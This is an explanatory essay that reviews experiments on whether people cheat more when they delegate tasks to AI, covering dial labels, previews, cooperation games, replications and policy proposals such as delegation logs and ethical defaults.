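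However, a human listener can make people more honest. For *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times in private and paid them two Swiss francs for each success they reported. The estimated cheating rate was 7.6% when students reported to a person over Skype and 23.4% when they filled in an online form. They cheated about as much with an automated voice system as with the form, even though the system played recordings of the experimenters' voices. The human agents in studies 3 and 4 read their instructions later, so principals may have felt little human presence while writing them. Human presence cannot explain the differences between the rules, training data and dial conditions, because participants in all three dealt only with a computer.

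Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and in study 2 they added a questionnaire on proneness to guilt and shame. They found no clear interpretation of the answers. This does not refute the argument, because a cheater who felt no guilt thanks to the dial could give the same rating as an honest participant with nothing to feel guilty about. But the researchers inferred the fall in moral cost from participants' behavior and have no direct measurement of it.

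A dictator game provides somewhat more direct evidence. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT. Participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it, as one would expect if they used it to shed some of their responsibility. The smaller gifts might partly reflect who chose to involve the AI, but generous people were more likely to do so than selfish ones.

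### An experiment with the dial alone

The three interfaces differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether moral distance explains the results. For example, only the dial describes the machine's goal in words. Engelmann and colleagues therefore used only the dial and varied two of its features. They recruited 788 English-speaking participants through Prolific. All of them had to delegate, and they could earn a bonus of 35 to 60 pence.

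Half of the participants could preview what the algorithm would do. They saw a table with ten example rolls, the number the algorithm would report for each at the current setting, and the total. They could try as many settings as they liked before choosing one. The other half saw only the dial. Separately, the labels at the ends of the dial were either "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" or "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The researchers predicted that both the preview and the moral labels would reduce cheating.

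In the table below, setting 1 is fully honest and setting 7 asks for the maximum. Each row covers about half of the participants.

| What participants saw | Average setting | Chose 1 | Chose 4 (midpoint) | Chose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 4.09 | 22% | 19% | 24% |
| Preview | 4.28 | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| Accuracy and profit labels | 4.80 | 11% | 20% | 31% |
| Honesty and cheating labels | 3.56 | 30% | 20% | 20% |

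The preview did not reduce cheating. Participants cheated slightly more with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.29). The moral labels did reduce cheating (P < 0.001), lowering the average bonus from 51 to 46 pence. Since honest reporting paid 35 pence, the labels removed roughly a third of the money that participants gained by cheating. Their effect did not depend significantly on whether people had the preview.

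Participants paid attention to the preview. Those who had it looked at an average of 7.5 settings before deciding, compared with 2.8 for the others. They also predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately, a task for which the researchers offered a bonus. People who had chosen high settings generally underestimated how much they would earn, though by less if they had the preview. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some may have done this to justify their choice or to preserve deniability, since they made the predictions after choosing a setting.

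### Ignorance, euphemism or permission

These results count against the idea that people cheat with the dial because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do. Someone who chooses a setting after watching the table turn a 3 into a 6 knows what it will do, yet the preview made no difference. A narrower deniability argument is still possible, in which people want to avoid naming the act, as they can with "maximize profit" but not with "maximize cheating". Effort cannot explain the effect of the labels, because both versions of the dial work the same way.

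People may also read "maximize profit" as permission. Engelmann and colleagues point out that there seems to be nothing wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment, especially when the researchers offer the option. Their participants rated high settings as more permissible with the profit label than with the cheating label (3.89 against 3.26 on average). They also felt they had been more honest (4.32 against 3.85), although they had asked for more false reports.

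People who think they have permission do not believe they are doing anything wrong, so unlike people seeking deniability, they have no guilt to avoid. The ratings seem to fit permission slightly better, but participants gave them after choosing a setting and may have been defending their choice. Guilt ratings were low with every version of the dial, which fits either explanation. The relabeled dial in supplemental study B does not separate the two explanations either, because both of its labels still referred to profit. A better test would keep "maximize profit" on the dial and add a plain statement that the rules require truthful reports. If people had mistaken the label for permission, the statement should remove most of the cheating.

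The dial's wording cannot fully explain the results. Even with "cheating" written on the dial, 70% of participants asked for at least some cheating, compared with about a quarter of those who wrote rules in studies 1 and 2. This comparison is rough because the samples differed, but another feature of the dial, such as its ease of use or its single honest setting, probably raises the measured rate of cheating.

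### Games with other players

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no sign that people cooperate less when a machine acts for them, as they should if delegating to a machine generally weakened moral restraint. In their experiment, each member of a group of six received 40 units and could put zero, two or four of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when they chose an artificial agent to play for them and seven of eight when they customized the agent.

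The improvement could be due to chance, since there were so few groups that two more successes would have raised the rate for human players from 67% to 83%. Still, the results give no reason to think that delegation made people more selfish. The researchers suggest that an agent works as a commitment device because, once the game starts, its owner cannot give in to temptation or retaliate when others contribute too little.

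The die-roll task offers no such benefit, because there is no other player whose cooperation could make honesty profitable. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a related case mathematically. Two players each gain by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. Some people will cooperate only if they expect the other player to do the same, and an AI that visibly cannot betray anyone gives them that assurance. The AI changes what the players expect of each other, while the model holds the moral cost of bad behavior fixed. The shared-risk game also involved no lying, and participants selected or programmed specific behavior. Its results therefore challenge the general claim that delegation makes people behave worse, but not the argument about vague instructions.

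RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports early findings from Inês Terrucha and Köbis, who plan to study 3,200 participants across four games. People were more generous in the dictator game when they delegated to AI than when they decided for themselves, but they cooperated less in the three games where the payoff depended on another player's choice. This is nearly the reverse of what moral distance would suggest. The dictator has no strategic reason to be generous, so if delegating makes selfishness feel less wrong, people should become more selfish most clearly in that game. In the other games, people may cooperate less because they expect less cooperation from others.

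Another large experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), measured how people treat someone who uses an AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, 49% of people cooperated when ChatGPT decided for their partner, compared with 56% when the partner decided personally. The experiment does not show whether people behave worse when they use an AI themselves.

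### Replications

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of rules, training data and the dial since *Nature* published the study in September 2025. The closest evidence comes from Engelmann and colleagues. In their version of the dial with the original labels, 11% of participants were fully honest, similar to the rates in studies 1 and 2. Their experiment had no self-report condition, so it reproduces the low honesty with the dial but not the gap between delegating and self-reporting. *Hey ChatGPT, lie for me! Delegating unethical behavior to AI* (Engelmann, 2026) describes two studies, one with traditional software and one with a live chatbot. Again, drawing attention to the ethics of the choice reduced requests for dishonesty, but explaining how the system worked did not.

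The effect of moral wording therefore seems to extend beyond dials. But this research comes from the same Max Planck center as the original study, and Raluca Rilla and Iyad Rahwan co-authored both the *Nature* paper and the paper on the dial experiment. A replication by another group would be valuable, especially if it included rules and training data.

### Proposals for design and policy

In the interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis calls for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and law enforcement. Studies 1 and 2 offer some support, since participants assigned to write rules cheated much less than those who used the dial. But nobody has tested such a limit in a tool that people use for work. Users often delegate because they do not want to specify every step, so they might switch to a product that still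 accepts goals.

Changing the wording would be less intrusive, and the experiment with the dial suggests that it can work. But companies have little reason to do it voluntarily. Köbis argues that the market often rewards AI systems that give users what they want, even when this is unethical. For example, the seller of a rental pricing tool marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" is unlikely to call that goal price-fixing.

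People more often demand explanations of how a system works, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations deploying them to interpret their output. The results from Engelmann and colleagues suggest that such explanations will do little to stop people who are willing to cheat, though they could still help others avoid cheating by accident.

Köbis also proposes delegation logs, which would record what people ask machines to do. No experiment has tested whether they deter cheating. Rahwan points out that a log might contain the instruction "maximize my profit" but not show whether the user meant it innocently. Köbis and colleagues recorded every instruction in their studies, and many participants still cheated, but they had no particular reason to fear a review. Dvorak and colleagues found that people delegated 41% of the time when their partner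 could not see it and 38% when their partner could. Visibility may matter a little, but perhaps only because people expected a partner who knew to treat them worse.

The third proposal, stronger ethical defaults, could mean that models should refuse dishonest requests. The tests of warnings in studies 3 and 4 are relevant to that reading, and the warning that worked best there was the hardest to use in practice. The proposal could also mean that a dial should start at "maximize accuracy", but no one has tested that default.

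Study 2 tested the paper's advice to give people the option of doing the task themselves. The option seems to help only by reducing how many people delegate, since it did not make delegators more honest. Köbis and colleagues also suggest making self-reporting the default, which might keep more people from delegating than an open choice does, but they did not test this.
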